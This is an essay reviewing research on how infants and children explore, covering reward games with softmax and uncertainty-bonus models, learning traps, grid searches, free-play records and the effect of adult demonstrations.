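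Software tracked the rope handle during the first 20 seconds of each turn. From one turn to the next, the infants pulled from a wider range of positions, regardless of what the experimenter had shown them. They then tried a box that did move, and the experimenter gave hints at fixed intervals until they got the toy. Infants who had varied their pulls more needed fewer hints (correlation −0.37).

No pull could have freed the first box, but the infants didn't know that, and a failed pull to the left at least showed them that pulling left hadn't worked. But the experimenters didn't control how much each infant varied her pulls, so the variety may not have caused the later success. More determined infants might have both varied their pulls more and succeeded more often later. Solby and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell directed exploration from random exploration. An infant yanking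 a rope in frustration will vary her pulls too.

### Forgetting and getting stuck

Some repetition may have no benefit. In a classic test of infants, a researcher repeatedly hides a toy in one place until the baby is used to finding it there, then hides it somewhere else while the baby watches. Babies often go back to the first place. Solby and colleagues cite research in which even 12-month-olds did this after a ten-second delay. Returning to an old action when another is available is called perseveration. Babies largely grow out of this mistake during their second year, but similar mistakes persist into the preschool years in other tasks that involve movement.

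A child who can't keep earlier results in mind may also repeat a test by accident, or run a good test and be unable to use the result. Bramley and colleagues found signs of the second problem. Among children who kept testing several switches at once to find the only one that worked, all 15 older children found it, but only 2 of the 6 younger children did. Six children are too few to be sure, but trying one switch at a time may be a sensible way for younger children to avoid losing track, even though it takes more tests on average.

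Moeller and colleagues' experiment with bricks may also show the effect of a heavier load. If children who understood the problem always chose the correct stick and the rest guessed, the results imply that about a third of children understood the version with two bricks. Only about one in seven understood the version with three bricks, where children chose correctly in 43 per cent of trials and guessing would have given 33 per cent.

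Young children may choose sensibly rather than at random, but from a crude picture of their surroundings, so their choices look wasteful to someone with a better one. *Structure inference in complex environments improves from childhood to adulthood* (2026) found that younger participants treated places of very different richness as if they were all alike, whereas older ones sorted them into different types. Yet people of all ages used their uncertainty to guide their decisions.

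Poor memory and poor inhibition also can't explain why similar children repeat themselves in one situation and not in another. The preschoolers with the magnetic board tried more blocks when the blocks had a familiar name, although both groups had the same number of blocks to keep track of. The 18-month-olds with the rope could have got stuck on one way of pulling, but they tried more positions as they went on.

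### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts that a different change to the game would make the apparently wasteful trials less common:

| Why the child runs the trials | What should make them less common |
|---|---|
| She thinks few things have an effect | She learns that most of the switches work |
| She doubts that the toy is reliable | The toy has worked the same way many times |
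| She enjoys control | The toy does the same things, but regardless of her actions |
| She takes on extra costs in play | An adult gives her a practical goal |
| She doesn't know what actions are possible | She has already seen all the actions that work |
| She forgets earlier results | The results stay in view |
| She can't stop herself from repeating an action | She hasn't just had success with it |

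Several of these reasons can apply to the same child. She may drop a stick twice to see what happens, a few more times to make sure, and then another five because she likes making it roll. To tell these reasons apart, researchers would have to look at how her behaviour changes over the repeats, not just count them.

Researchers could ask older children before each trial what will happen. If a child keeps predicting correctly and says she is certain, she probably isn't repeating the action to find out what it does. Toddlers can't answer such questions, so researchers could instead secretly change what the toy does after one, five or ten repeats, using a different group of toddlers for each. If toddlers looked at the new result for longer after ten repeats than after one, the extra repeats had probably made them more certain of the old result. If they looked no longer after ten repeats than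 after five, the later repeats had probably taught them little about what the toy would do, and control or enjoyment would better explain those repeats.

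## Reward games with children and adults

In most of the experiments so far, a child lost nothing by trying one more thing with a toy. In reward games, she chooses repeatedly between options that give stickers or coins, and trying an uncertain option may earn her less than the best one would have. Psychologists call this a bandit task, after the "one-armed bandits" in casinos. If the rewards from each option never change, she should explore just long enough to find the best option and then stick with it. Most adults do roughly this, but children often don't, and researchers disagree about why.

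### Noise and bonuses

The standard formula for random exploration is called softmax. If $V_i$ is what the player expects option $i$ to pay, she chooses it with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{V_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{V_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, which sets how often she tries worse-looking options. Suppose a red button pays 10 stickers and a blue one pays 8. At a temperature of 1 she presses blue 12 per cent of the time, and at a temperature of 4 she presses it 38 per cent of the time. The formula takes no account of how well she knows the blue button.

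For directed exploration, researchers add a bonus for uncertainty:

$$U_i=V_i+\beta\sigma_i.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is how uncertain she is about the option and $\beta$ is the weight she gives to uncertainty. Suppose her uncertainty is 0.5 for red and 3 for blue. With a weight of 1, red is worth 10.5 and blue is worth 11, so she prefers blue. With a weight of 0.2, red is worth 10.1 and blue is worth 8.6, so she prefers red. The two are worth the same at a weight of 0.8. As she learns more about blue, her uncertainty about it shrinks, and so does the bonus.

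Most models use both formulas, putting $U_i$ in place of $V_i$ in softmax. But noise and a bonus can produce the same behaviour. A child who presses blue 38 per cent of the time may have a temperature of 4 and no bonus, or a temperature of 1 and a bonus weight of 0.6. To find out which, we could let her learn as much about blue as she knows about red, much as with the music box in the first section. If she still expects 8 stickers from blue, the noisy child will keep pressing it 38 per cent of the time, but the child with the bonus will press it only 12 per cent of the time. A game can separate the two kinds of exploration only if some options are better known than others and the payoffs don't explain the difference.

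### Passing up the best machine

Nathaniel Blanco and Vladimir Sloutsky of Ohio State University had four- and five-year-olds and adults collect rewards by clicking on cartoon creatures. The children kept returning to creatures that gave smaller rewards, though 20 of 22 knew which one gave the most, according to Neuroscience News' *Young Children Would Rather Explore Than Get Rewards*. They explored systematically, rarely leaving any creature untried for long. In a second game, players could see the rewards for three of the four options, while the fourth was hidden. Adults chose the best option 94 per cent of the time and children 40 per cent, according to International Business Times' *New study shows children prefer systematic exploration over rewards*. Most children were drawn to the hidden option, but a few almost always avoided it.

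Sumner, Steyvers and Sarnecka (2019), in *It's not the treasure, it's the hunt*, made the game easier to follow. They gave each of 159 children, aged from just under three to almost nine, 15 coins to spend on three machines. Each coin released a ball, which was either green with a sticker inside or red and empty. One machine always gave a green ball, one gave a green ball every other time, and one never did. The balls stayed in view, so the children didn't have to remember what each machine had done. A child who tried each machine once and then stayed with the best one would win 13 or 14 stickers, while a child who used the machines in turn would win 7 or 8.

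The children put 45 per cent of their coins into the best machine, only slightly more than the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. But afterwards 128 of the 159 named it as their favourite, nearly always because it gave the most green balls. Some may have worked this out only towards the end, since the experimenters didn't ask until the coins had run out. Age made no difference to how often children chose the best machine.

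Many children tried the machines from left to right, and some did so throughout the game. Sumner and colleagues suspected that they were trying to learn about all the machines. To test this, they gave 72 students the same game and told some of them to learn how often each machine gave a reward. They conclude that the students told to learn explored much as the children did, but the results are inconclusive. These students used the best machine more often than the children did and less often than students given the children's instructions, but neither difference was statistically significant. The instructions also had no effect on how often students switched machines. Students switched on about 60 per cent of turns, compared with 81 per cent for the children.

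Checking poor options makes sense if they might improve. *Expecting the unexpected* (Li, Sumner and colleagues, 2019) tested 74 children aged 6 to 12 and 139 adults in a game where they chose between four monsters that gave 6, 3, 2 and 1 stars. For some players, the worst monster began to give 8 stars after 40 of the 80 turns. Children were more likely than adults to discover the change, and they better remembered how many stars each monster gave.

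Even in this game, exploring constantly earns fewer stars than never exploring. A player who always picks the 6-star monster gets 480 stars. One who chooses at random for the first 40 turns averages 3 stars a turn, so even if she then switches to the 8-star monster at once and stays with it, she finishes with 120 + 320 = 440. Checking now and then earns more than either. A player who usually picks the 6-star monster but tries the worst one every tenth turn loses 5 stars each time, or 20 before the change. After the change, she gains 2 stars a turn for at least 30 turns, or at least 60 in all.

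### Learning traps

A player who stops exploring too soon may also keep a false belief. If she wrongly thinks an option is bad, she avoids it and never sees the evidence that would correct her. Psychologists call this a learning trap. For example, someone who never flies again after one frightening flight won't find out that most flights are fine.

In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) used a game in which avoiding losses could keep players from learning. The player saw 16 blocks one at a time and decided whether to put each on a machine or put it away. The blocks had spots or stripes, in black or white, with four blocks of each kind. For some players, each white striped block put on the machine lost them two stickers and every other block earned them one. Putting a block away neither won nor lost stickers, but the player didn't find out what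 the block would have done.

Suppose a player has seen a black striped block win and a white striped block lose. She would naturally conclude that white blocks are bad. She then puts away the white spotted blocks too, so she never finds out that they would have won.

Whether she should risk a white spotted block depends on how many are still to come. If she thinks it will win with probability $p$, one try earns her

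$$p-2(1-p)=3p-2$$

stickers on average, so on the last one she should take the risk only if $p$ is above two-thirds. But if she tries the first of the four and it wins, she can go on to win with the other three. Assuming that all four behave alike, the average gain is then

$$4p-2(1-p)=6p-2,$$

and the risk is worth taking whenever $p$ is above one-third. A sensible player who is fairly sure that white is bad should therefore still test a white spotted block early on.

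Most adults fell into the trap. In the first experiment, with 42 adults, 10 per cent ended up with the correct rule and 69 per cent with a simpler one based on colour alone or pattern alone. The researchers then compared 64 children with 45 adults, asking them on the first four turns to guess whether each block would win:

| | Ages 4 to 5 | Ages 6 to 7 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning blocks they put on the machine | 89% | 77% | 70% |
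| Estimated chance of trying a block they expected to lose | 76% | 29% | 6% |
| Odds of learning the correct rule, compared with adults | 10.4 times | 3.4 times | |
| Average stickers or stars at the end | 8.75 | 10.53 | 11.16 |

The children tried blocks that they expected would make them lose stickers. They weren't simply more hopeful than the adults, since both groups made similar guesses about the blocks. By trying these blocks, the children learned more but finished with fewer stickers, and the loss was clear for the youngest.

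Children learned more than adults because they tried more blocks. Among players who had tried the same number, children were no more likely than adults to know the rule. When the experimenter chose the blocks and showed all four kinds, 59 per cent of four- and five-year-olds and 43 per cent of adults learned the correct rule. When she left out one of the kinds that mattered, only 16 per cent of the children and 6 per cent of the adults did.

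The children and adults played under somewhat different conditions. The children played in person and could see their tested blocks sorted onto a sheet with a happy face and one with a sad face. The adults played online, for two cents a star, without these sheets. But the age gap disappeared once Liquin and Gopnik accounted for how many blocks each player had tried, so the sheets probably don't explain much of it. Children also didn't reliably do better than adults when asked about blue blocks with the same patterns.

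This game shows what children can learn by exploring, but it is less informative about why they explore. A child who put blocks on the machine without thinking would escape the trap just as well as a curious one. In the last part of the study, four- and five-year-olds still put 57 per cent of the losing blocks on the machine after the experimenter had told them the rule and demonstrated it, compared with 7 per cent for adults. The children had nothing left to learn about those blocks, so they can't have been choosing them only for information. Liquin and Gopnik suggest that children enjoy making the machine do something, even with a losing block.

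### Grids of hidden rewards

To measure noise and bonuses separately, researchers need a game with many options, some of which the player knows better than others. Eric Schulz (not the Laura Schulz of the lever experiments) and his colleagues used a grid of tiles in *Searching for Rewards Like a Child Means Less Generalization* (2019). Each tile hid a reward, and nearby tiles had similar rewards, so a player who found a good tile could expect its neighbours to be good too. Players could use their 25 clicks on new tiles or on ones they had already opened.

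The researchers tested 55 children aged 7 to 8, 55 aged 9 to 11, and 50 adults. Adults scored higher, but children opened more different tiles, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Children's Preference for Learning Could Help Create Curious AI*. Adults made 32 per cent of their clicks on tiles they had already opened, compared with about 6 per cent for children. The researchers fitted a model to estimate how far each player generalised from one tile to its neighbours, how much weight they gave to uncertainty, and how random their choices were (the "temperature"). Children generalised less and gave more weight to uncertainty, but their temperatures were no higher than adults'. This suggests that they explore by seeking out uncertain options rather than by choosing at random.

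Meder, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Development of directed and random exploration in children*, got a different answer from younger children. They tested 102 children aged 4 to 9 on a similar grid of 64 tiles, using darker shades of red for bigger rewards so that nobody had to read numbers. Temperature fell clearly with age (rank correlation −0.23). The weight on uncertainty fell only slightly (−0.14), and by one standard measure the data were no more likely if there was a real decline than if there was none. Meder and colleagues set their results beside the earlier ones:

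| Players | Weight on uncertainty | Temperature | Predictive accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 4 to 6 (Meder and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Ages 7 to 9 (Meder and colleagues) | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Ages 7 to 8 (Eric Schulz and colleagues) | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Ages 9 to 11 (Eric Schulz and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Adults (Eric Schulz and colleagues) | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

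The difference in temperature between the two youngest groups is large. In a choice between two tiles whose values differ by 0.1 on the model's scale, a player with a temperature of 0.18 picks the worse tile 36 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a player with a temperature of 0.04.

The studies conflict much less when we account for the children's ages. Noise seems to fall until about age seven or eight and then stay low, while eleven-year-olds still give uncertainty more weight than adults do. Eric Schulz and his colleagues tested no children young enough to show the drop in noise. Meder and colleagues take the drop as support for Gopnik's idea that search starts wide and narrows with age.

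I would put more trust in the table's lower rows than in its top one.

 

The model predicted the youngest children's clicks poorly. With an accuracy of 0.09, it typically gave the tile a child clicked a probability of about $64^{-0.91}$, or 1 in 44, compared with 1 in 64 for blind guessing. For the children aged 7 to 9, the probability was about 1 in 30. Meder and colleagues still found the fall in temperature after accounting for how well the model fitted each child, but the model doesn't explain most of what a five-year-old does on the grid.

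It's also unclear how well these children tracked their own uncertainty. In a final round, Meder and colleagues asked them to predict the shade of five unopened tiles and say how sure they were. The younger group did worse than random guessing, partly because they gave the lightest or darkest possible shade in 31 per cent of their answers. Neither group's confidence was reliably related to accuracy. Children may keep track of uncertainty without being able to report it on a slider, but these answers don't show that they do. The better evidence, mentioned in the last section, comes from *Structure inference in complex environments improves from childhood to adulthood*, which found that people of all ages used their uncertainty to guide their choices.

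### What's in the box?

In *What's in the Box?*, Lapidow and Bonawitz (2023) asked whether preschoolers explore more when they can use what they find out. Children aged about four and five collected marbles for a marble run by choosing between two paper boxes. One box was open and showed two dots, which meant it was worth two marbles, and the other was closed.

In the first experiment, 18 children knew nothing about what the closed boxes might hold, and the experimenter opened the ones they chose only at the end. They picked the closed box 36 per cent of the time. In the second, the experimenter showed 24 children the contents of eight matching boxes, then closed the boxes, shuffled them and drew one. These children picked the closed box 58 per cent of the time. Their estimated chance of choosing it rose from 32 per cent when the eight boxes held on average a quarter as much as the open box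 to 81 per cent when they held four times as much. The published standard errors for comparisons between neighbouring ratios are far too small for 24 children, so only the overall trend deserves much weight.

The third experiment tested the value of information directly. It had three groups of 18 children:

| What happened to the closed boxes | How often children chose one |
|---|---|
| The experimenter opened each at once, and the same kind came back next turn | 77% |
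| The experimenter opened each at once, but a new kind came next turn | 54% |
| The same kind came back, but the experimenter opened the chosen boxes only at the end | 42% |

Only the children in the top row could use what they found to choose better next time. The experimenter secretly controlled the contents so that the closed boxes held about as much reward as the open ones. The groups already differed on the first turn, before anyone had opened a closed box.

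This is the best evidence from these games that young children's exploration is partly directed. Noise moves choices between two options towards 50 per cent, so noise alone can't explain a child picking the closed box 77 per cent of the time when its reward is no greater than the open one's. A simple love of surprises doesn't explain the result either, because the children in the middle row got their surprise just as quickly.

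But Lapidow and Bonawitz cite an experiment by Zhuang and others in which five- and six-year-olds, unlike older children and adults, didn't explore more when they had more choices ahead of them. Perhaps young children find it easier to see that the same boxes are staying on the table than to work out what a discovery is worth over the next ten turns.

### What else a high temperature can mean

A fitted temperature goes up whenever a child makes choices that the rest of the model can't explain, so it doesn't directly measure her wish to explore. A child who is looking out of the window, has forgotten which machine won, or doesn't much want a sticker will also get a high temperature.

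Indifference to the reward is especially hard to rule out, because softmax divides value by temperature. A child who cares half as much about stickers chooses each option with the same probability as one who cares fully but has twice the temperature. For example, payoffs of 10 and 8 at a temperature of 4 give the same probabilities as payoffs of 2.5 and 2 at a temperature of 1. No statistical method can distinguish these children using only their choices in a single game, so researchers have to change the rewards or the instructions.

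Young children care about rewards to some extent. In the paper-box study, preschoolers responded to how many marbles they could expect. Liquin and Gopnik did not promise children that they could keep the stickers they won in one experiment, but let them keep the stickers in a later one. The children explored widely in both. Dahmani, Amir and Gopnik report in *Beyond Rewards* that American children aged 3 to 8 choose uncertain options at very high rates even when adults explicitly tell them to seek rewards. Still, nobody has shown that a sticker means as much to a four-year-old as two cents or course credit does to an adult.

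Forgetting is an easier explanation to test. It can't be the only reason children explored so much in both games, because the children with the three machines could see every ball they had won, and the tiles on the grid kept their colours after a click. But a child may check again because she doesn't trust her memory, even when it is right. Neuroscience News' *Children’s Curiosity or Memory Gaps?* describes an Ohio State study in which children gathered more information than they needed even though they knew the solution. The researchers couldn't say whether the cause was curiosity or immature working memory.

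Inattention should make choices erratic, but many children's choices are orderly. A child who repeatedly uses three machines from left to right is predictable. However, because she uses them equally often, a model based only on each machine's rewards will give her an extremely high temperature, which indicates nearly random choice. Blanco and Sloutsky avoid this mistake by accounting for how long each option has gone untried.

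Orderly choices aren't necessarily directed at uncertainty, though. A child who goes from left to right may just like going in order, but she will look as if she is checking whatever she is least sure of, because the next machine is always the one she has left alone longest. Gao and Sloutsky (2025) acknowledge in *Perceptual Novelty Drives Early Exploration in a Bottom-Up Manner* that the preference for neglected options in their own model may come from uncertainty or from a dislike of repeating the last choice.

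Researchers have also tested whether children stop exploring when the uncertainty is removed. Li and colleagues gave some players full feedback about the rewards, so they had no clear need to try low-reward monsters to learn about them. The 24 children in this experiment, again aged 6 to 12, kept exploring. But Sumner and colleagues cite two studies in which children who got all the information anyway chose the best option. Li and colleagues' game included a hidden change, so perhaps their players had more reason to stay alert. If children explore just as much when they have nothing to find out, an uncertainty bonus is the wrong explanation.

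### New or merely unknown?

An option that a child has never tried is usually both uncertain and visually new. Researchers whose model includes only uncertainty will therefore classify her choice as directed exploration even if she chose the option only because its colour or picture was new. Meder and colleagues noticed that some children were excited just to reveal a new tile.

Gao and Sloutsky tried to separate novelty from uncertainty. In their first experiment, 30 four-year-olds, 32 children aged five to six and 32 adults collected gold coins from cartoon animals on coloured squares. After practice with three familiar options, they also saw a fourth, which had a new colour and a new animal on every turn. It paid about 11 coins on average, compared with 20 for the best option. Its payoff was also unpredictable, so a preference for it could still have come from uncertainty rather than novelty.

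In the second experiment, there was no uncertainty about the new-looking option's payoff, which was the lowest of any option. Novelty still dominated the four-year-olds' choices, but not those of the older children and adults. The four-year-olds preferred the new-looking option only when they could see the novelty before choosing, not when they could only anticipate that something new would appear. Children who wanted to find out about new things should have chosen them in both cases, so Gao and Sloutsky conclude that novelty captures young children's attention automatically, and that young children have trouble shifting it elsewhere.

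The difference may have another explanation. To be drawn by novelty she can't yet see, a four-year-old has to remember what a signal means and imagine what will follow, which is harder than looking at a new picture. She might want new things but not realise where to get them. Even so, the result weakens Blanco and Sloutsky's conclusion from their creature game that a drive to stockpile information largely shapes children's seemingly erratic choices. It is less of a problem for the findings with paper boxes. In the third experiment, all three groups had closed boxes of an unfamiliar kind in front of them, but only one group kept getting new kinds, and it chose them 54 per cent of the time. If novelty had been the main attraction, that group should have explored most.

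A four-year-old who passes up the best option may be choosing partly at random, trying something because it is new, enjoying the machine or looking for information she can use. The experiments show that each probably plays some part, but no researcher has used a single game to measure all four in the same children.

Toddlers hardly appear in this research. The youngest child in any of these experiments was two years and eleven months old, and most were at least four. A player has to understand the rules, want the prize and keep choosing for several turns, and some preschoolers can't do this. In their third experiment, for instance, Lapidow and Bonawitz replaced nine children who failed a practice question about which of two boxes held more.

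Estimating a two-year-old's temperature by extending the trend back from older children would be risky. The grid model already explains little of what the youngest players do, and the temperature it gives for a two-year-old might mostly reflect her not understanding the game. A fairer test would need no instructions, only a few things to reach for and a result the toddler plainly enjoys. It would also need options that are equally good and equally new to look at, but that she has had different chances to learn about.

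## Records of free play from age two to twelve

Unlike a reward game, a toy has no rules to understand, so some researchers have given children a toy or a tablet, set no goal and logged everything the children touched. In reward games, children seem to choose less variably as they grow up, but in these records of play, it is mostly the younger children who repeat themselves and the older ones who try more things.

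### Cooking for monsters

Pelz and Kidd (2020), in *The elaboration of exploratory play*, gave a tablet game to 105 children aged 22 months to 12 years. The child takes food from a fridge, prepares it, adds salt or pepper if she likes, and feeds it to a monster. One monster dislikes raw lemon but loves it blended. The game has no points, and the researcher demonstrated only a single touch before handing over the tablet.

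Pelz and Kidd measured how repetitive each child's play was by compressing the list of objects she touched in the first five minutes, much as a computer zips a file. The program replaces sequences that have already occurred with a short instruction, so repetitive lists make smaller files. If a child touches a tomato (A), a carrot (B) and a steak (C) in the order ABCABCABCABC, the program can store "ABC, then go back three and copy nine". Counting the touches of each object would not reveal this pattern, because she touched all three foods equally often. Longer lists also make bigger files, so Pelz and Kidd adjusted for the number of touches.

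The younger children's lists compressed more, which means the children repeated themselves more. Younger children might have had trouble finding their way to the cooking screens, so the main analysis covered only the choice of food. The trend was stronger when Pelz and Kidd included everything else.

A child could get a high score without a plan, because random choices among the eight foods would be very hard to compress and so would look like sophisticated exploration. This makes it more surprising that the youngest children had the lowest scores, since they should have had the highest if they had chosen most randomly.

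Older children also discovered more objects per touch. Some of this was probably just better aim, because younger children more often touched parts of the screen where nothing happens, and those touches counted too.

### Stay, switch or end

Compression gives one score for several things that may change separately. A child can score low because she keeps touching the same food or because she keeps touching the same few foods in the same order. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* (Colantonio, Bass and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler method on five datasets, covering 662 play sessions by 432 children aged 3 to 11.

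After each action, a child can stay with the same target, switch to another or end the session. Her three scores are the shares of these choices, so they add up to 1. Suppose three children each click ten times on a toy with a fan (F), a light (L), a horn (H), a door (D) and a bell (B):

| Clicks | Stay | Switch | End | Different parts tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F F F F F L L L L L | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
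| F L F L F L F L F L | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 |
| F F L L H H D D B B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5 |

The child who alternates between the fan and the light gets the highest switch score possible in ten clicks but never tries the horn, the door or the bell. The child who clicks each part twice in a row gets a much lower switch score, though she tries all five. Both have an end score of 0.1 because one of their ten choices was to stop. The end score therefore depends on how many actions a child takes, not on how long she plays.

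Across all the sessions, stay scores fell with age (correlation −0.18) and switch scores rose (0.16). But the five datasets came from three kinds of task, and only one kind showed this pattern:

| Task | Ages | Sessions | What counted as staying | Stay score and age | Switch score and age | End score and age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New toys on a screen | 3 to 8 | 428 | Clicking the same part again | −0.25 | 0.29 | −0.19 |
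| Envelopes with small toys inside | 5 to 8 | 163 | Choosing the same colour again | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| Science facts on a screen | 5 to 11 | 71 | Choosing the same topic again | 0.05 | −0.12 | 0.23 |

Colantonio and colleagues point out that the envelope and science tasks had fewer sessions, which makes a trend harder to detect. But having fewer sessions doesn't by itself remove a trend, and the envelope correlations were close to zero.

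A likelier reason is that "staying" meant different things. A child who stayed with the topic of seals heard a new fact about seals each time, until she had heard all five. A child who stayed with blue envelopes could open another one and find a different toy. The new toys were the only case where staying usually meant doing the same thing again. So the data suggest that children repeat actions less as they get older, but not that they become less inclined to stick with a subject.

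Colantonio and colleagues also write that older children ended their play sooner. The pooled data fit this claim, since end scores rose slightly with age (0.12). On the new toys, however, end scores fell with age, and older children took more actions before stopping. The pooled figure may be positive because the science task, which had the oldest children on average, needed fewer clicks.

After playing with the new toys, 214 children answered questions about where to click to produce each effect. Older children got more right (correlation 0.30). They would probably remember more even if everyone played the same way, so this doesn't show that varied play helped them learn. Researchers could test this by comparing children of the same age who switched more often with those who switched less.

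There is also a problem with how the researchers counted clicks on the background. They treated the blank area around each toy as a single target, so a child who clicked on two different blank spots in a row "stayed". Suppose a girl clicks at random, hitting the background half of the time and each of ten parts 5 per cent of the time. The chance that her next click counts as staying is

$$0.5^2+10\times0.05^2=0.275.$$

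If she clicked just as randomly but never missed the toy, it would be 0.1. So poor aim could explain some of the younger children's apparent repetition. It can't explain Pelz and Kidd's main result, which is based only on touches on food.

Research with physical toys shows a similar trend. Bass and Bonawitz (2024), in *Early environments and exploration in the preschool years*, pooled four of their laboratory's experiments, with 278 children aged from almost four to almost six. Older children tried a wider variety of actions, though the correlation was only 0.17, and Bass and Bonawitz report no clear link with age for their other five measures of play. Children from poorer neighbourhoods also tried a wider variety of actions, and the correlation with income was slightly stronger, at −0.19. Bass and Bonawitz warn that few of their tests gave a significant result, so the true effects may be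 smaller.

### What a teacher leaves out

In most of these sessions with new toys, an adult had first shown the child something the toy could do, and a demonstration can itself make children repeat an action.

In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 children aged four to six a toy made of coloured pipes with four hidden functions. One tube squeaked when pulled, another lit up, a pad played notes, and a pair of tubes held a mirror. The experimenter told one group she would show them how her toy worked, and pulled the squeaking tube. She did the same for a second group, but then stopped, saying she had forgotten to write something down. A third group saw her set off the squeak, apparently by accident, and a fourth saw no squeak. She told all the children to see if they could figure out how the toy worked.

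| What the child saw | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of three | Share of playtime spent on the squeaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full demonstration | 4.00 | 0.72 | 68% |
| A demonstration that broke off | 5.30 | 1.30 | 53% |
| An apparent accident | 5.90 | 1.20 | 38% |
| No squeak | 6.15 | 1.15 | |

The children who had a full demonstration also stopped playing soonest. But they had tried fewer kinds of action even in the first minute, so the shorter playtime doesn't explain the difference.

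Bonawitz and colleagues argue that these children made a reasonable inference. A helpful teacher who knows a toy will show everything interesting about it, so if she shows only a squeak, there is probably nothing else to find.

For example, suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the toy only squeaks or that it also has a light. She believes that a teacher who knew about a light would leave it out only one time in ten. After a lesson about the squeak alone, the probability of a light is

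$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times1}\approx0.09.$$

If a search would certainly reveal any light, its expected information gain is now 0.44 bits. If the squeak was an accident, it gives her no evidence about a light, and the expected gain is still 1 bit. So the child who keeps pulling the squeaker may be exploring less because she has less reason to explore.

The experimenter also looked at and talked to the children whose lesson she interrupted, yet they explored more, which suggests that children don't just copy adults who do this. In a second experiment, children explored less after overhearing a lesson to another child, but not after overhearing one to an adult. This also fits the inference, because a teacher would tell another child what a child needs to know, but might leave out things that an adult already knows.

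Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, repeated part of this experiment in Hungary with 148 children of the same age and a different toy. Children who had a full demonstration tried 4.4 kinds of action on average, compared with 6.2 when the experimenter broke off the demonstration. Other children found a function by themselves, and the experimenter then told them, "This is how this toy can be played with!" They tried 5.8 kinds. Like the children who had a full demonstration, they spent about half their playtime on the function they already knew, but they explored the rest of the toy more.

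So an adult can point out something worth attention without making the child ignore everything else. But the evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the averages. Zsoldos and Király replaced ten children in the two self-discovery groups who wouldn't or couldn't find a function, so these groups may have ended up with keener explorers. When the researchers combined the groups in another way, instruction reduced variety overall.

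Older children in Hungary also tried more kinds of action. But most of them, like most of the children in Bass and Bonawitz's data, had either seen a demonstration or had an adult respond to what they found. In Colantonio and colleagues' study, the children who played with toys all saw two demonstrations, one deliberate and one apparently accidental, and played with a different toy after each. If younger children rely more on what adults show them, they could look more repetitive in these studies than they would be alone. Pelz and Kidd's game is better evidence on this point, because its demonstration was a single touch.

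### Why toys and reward games seem to disagree

Meder and colleagues found that children's choices on the grid of coloured tiles became much less random between the ages of four and nine. Colantonio and colleagues argue that if younger children were also more random with toys, they should have switched more than older children, but they switched less.

The two kinds of research may disagree partly because they measure different things. The child alternating between a fan and a light, for example, switches constantly but tries very little. But the trends still go in opposite directions when researchers count different actions in both. Older children tried more different actions in the new-toy tasks, while on a similar grid, children opened more different tiles than adults.

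Rewards provide a better explanation. In a game with one good machine and two poor ones, a child who knows which is best loses stickers every time she tries another, whereas she loses almost nothing by moving on to another part of a toy. Both trends could therefore come from older children learning more quickly what each option does. This would let them settle on the best machine sooner in a reward game and move on to the next part sooner with a toy.

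This would also explain why adults, who stick with the best option in reward games, explore widely when there is no reward. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), 26 children aged eight and over and 24 adults played Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes. They gathered materials, built tools and met monsters, with no stated goal and no visible score. The adults got into more varied situations than the children did.

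The children did as well as the adults on a measure that Lidayan and colleagues call "information gain". It measures how new each action is in the situation where the player tries it, even if the action does nothing, so it differs from the expected information gain described in the first section. A child who tries to build a table without any wood scores for novelty but gets no further in the game. So the children may have tried as many new things as the adults, but fewer that helped them progress in the game. The adults may also have had more practice with games of this kind.

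In *Emerging adaptivity in probability learning* (2025), three- and four-year-olds playing a game of repeated choices for rewards tended to repeat themselves, and children varied their choices more from about the age of six. If rewards were the only difference, the youngest children should have varied their choices most. Adults were better at resisting the urge to explore and choosing what was rewarded. Variety may therefore rise in early childhood and fall later, at least in some games. But children aged from about three to eight switched on most turns in the game with three sticker machines, so results for the youngest players differ even among games with rewards.

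Colantonio and colleagues suggest that children's expectations also matter. An adult who wants to know why a lamp won't light will check the bulb and the plug. A young child who knows less about lamps may also try talking to it. Both choose sensibly given what they believe, but the child has more possibilities to check. With an unfamiliar toy, adults and children have equally little idea which part hides a surprise, so this difference disappears.

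They add that young children may choose randomly when working out the best choice is too hard, as on a large grid, and explore in a more directed way when a toy has a few obvious parts. This explanation fits the monsters' kitchen less well, because its eight foods, six ways of preparing them and three seasoning choices make 144 simple meals, more than twice the number of tiles on the grid that Meder and colleagues used. However, the children chose from only eight foods at a time, and Pelz and Kidd mainly analysed that choice.

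None of this explains why younger children repeat an action when they could easily try something else. Pelz and Kidd think working memory is a likely reason. A three-year-old who blends a lemon once may not remember what the monster did, so she needs to see it several times before she can use what she saw. Repetition would then be a sensible way to learn with a weak memory. But Pelz and Kidd didn't measure memory, and children might equally repeat an action because they have difficulty stopping. The new-toy records offer one way to check. If repetition helps memory, children who clicked a part more often should be better at remembering what it does than children of the same age who clicked it less.

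Children may also play for reasons that neither kind of research measures. *Children's play differs from both exploring and exploiting* investigates whether children sometimes play without seeking either information or reward. A child who makes the monster spit out the same salty lemon six times may find it funny.

### Small effects and missing toddlers

Age only weakly predicts how a particular child will play. The correlation of −0.18 means age accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in stay scores, and even on the new toys it accounts for only 6 per cent. In Pelz and Kidd's game, where the children's ages ranged much more widely, it accounted for 14 per cent. All these figures come from comparing different children, so they don't show how any one child changes with age.

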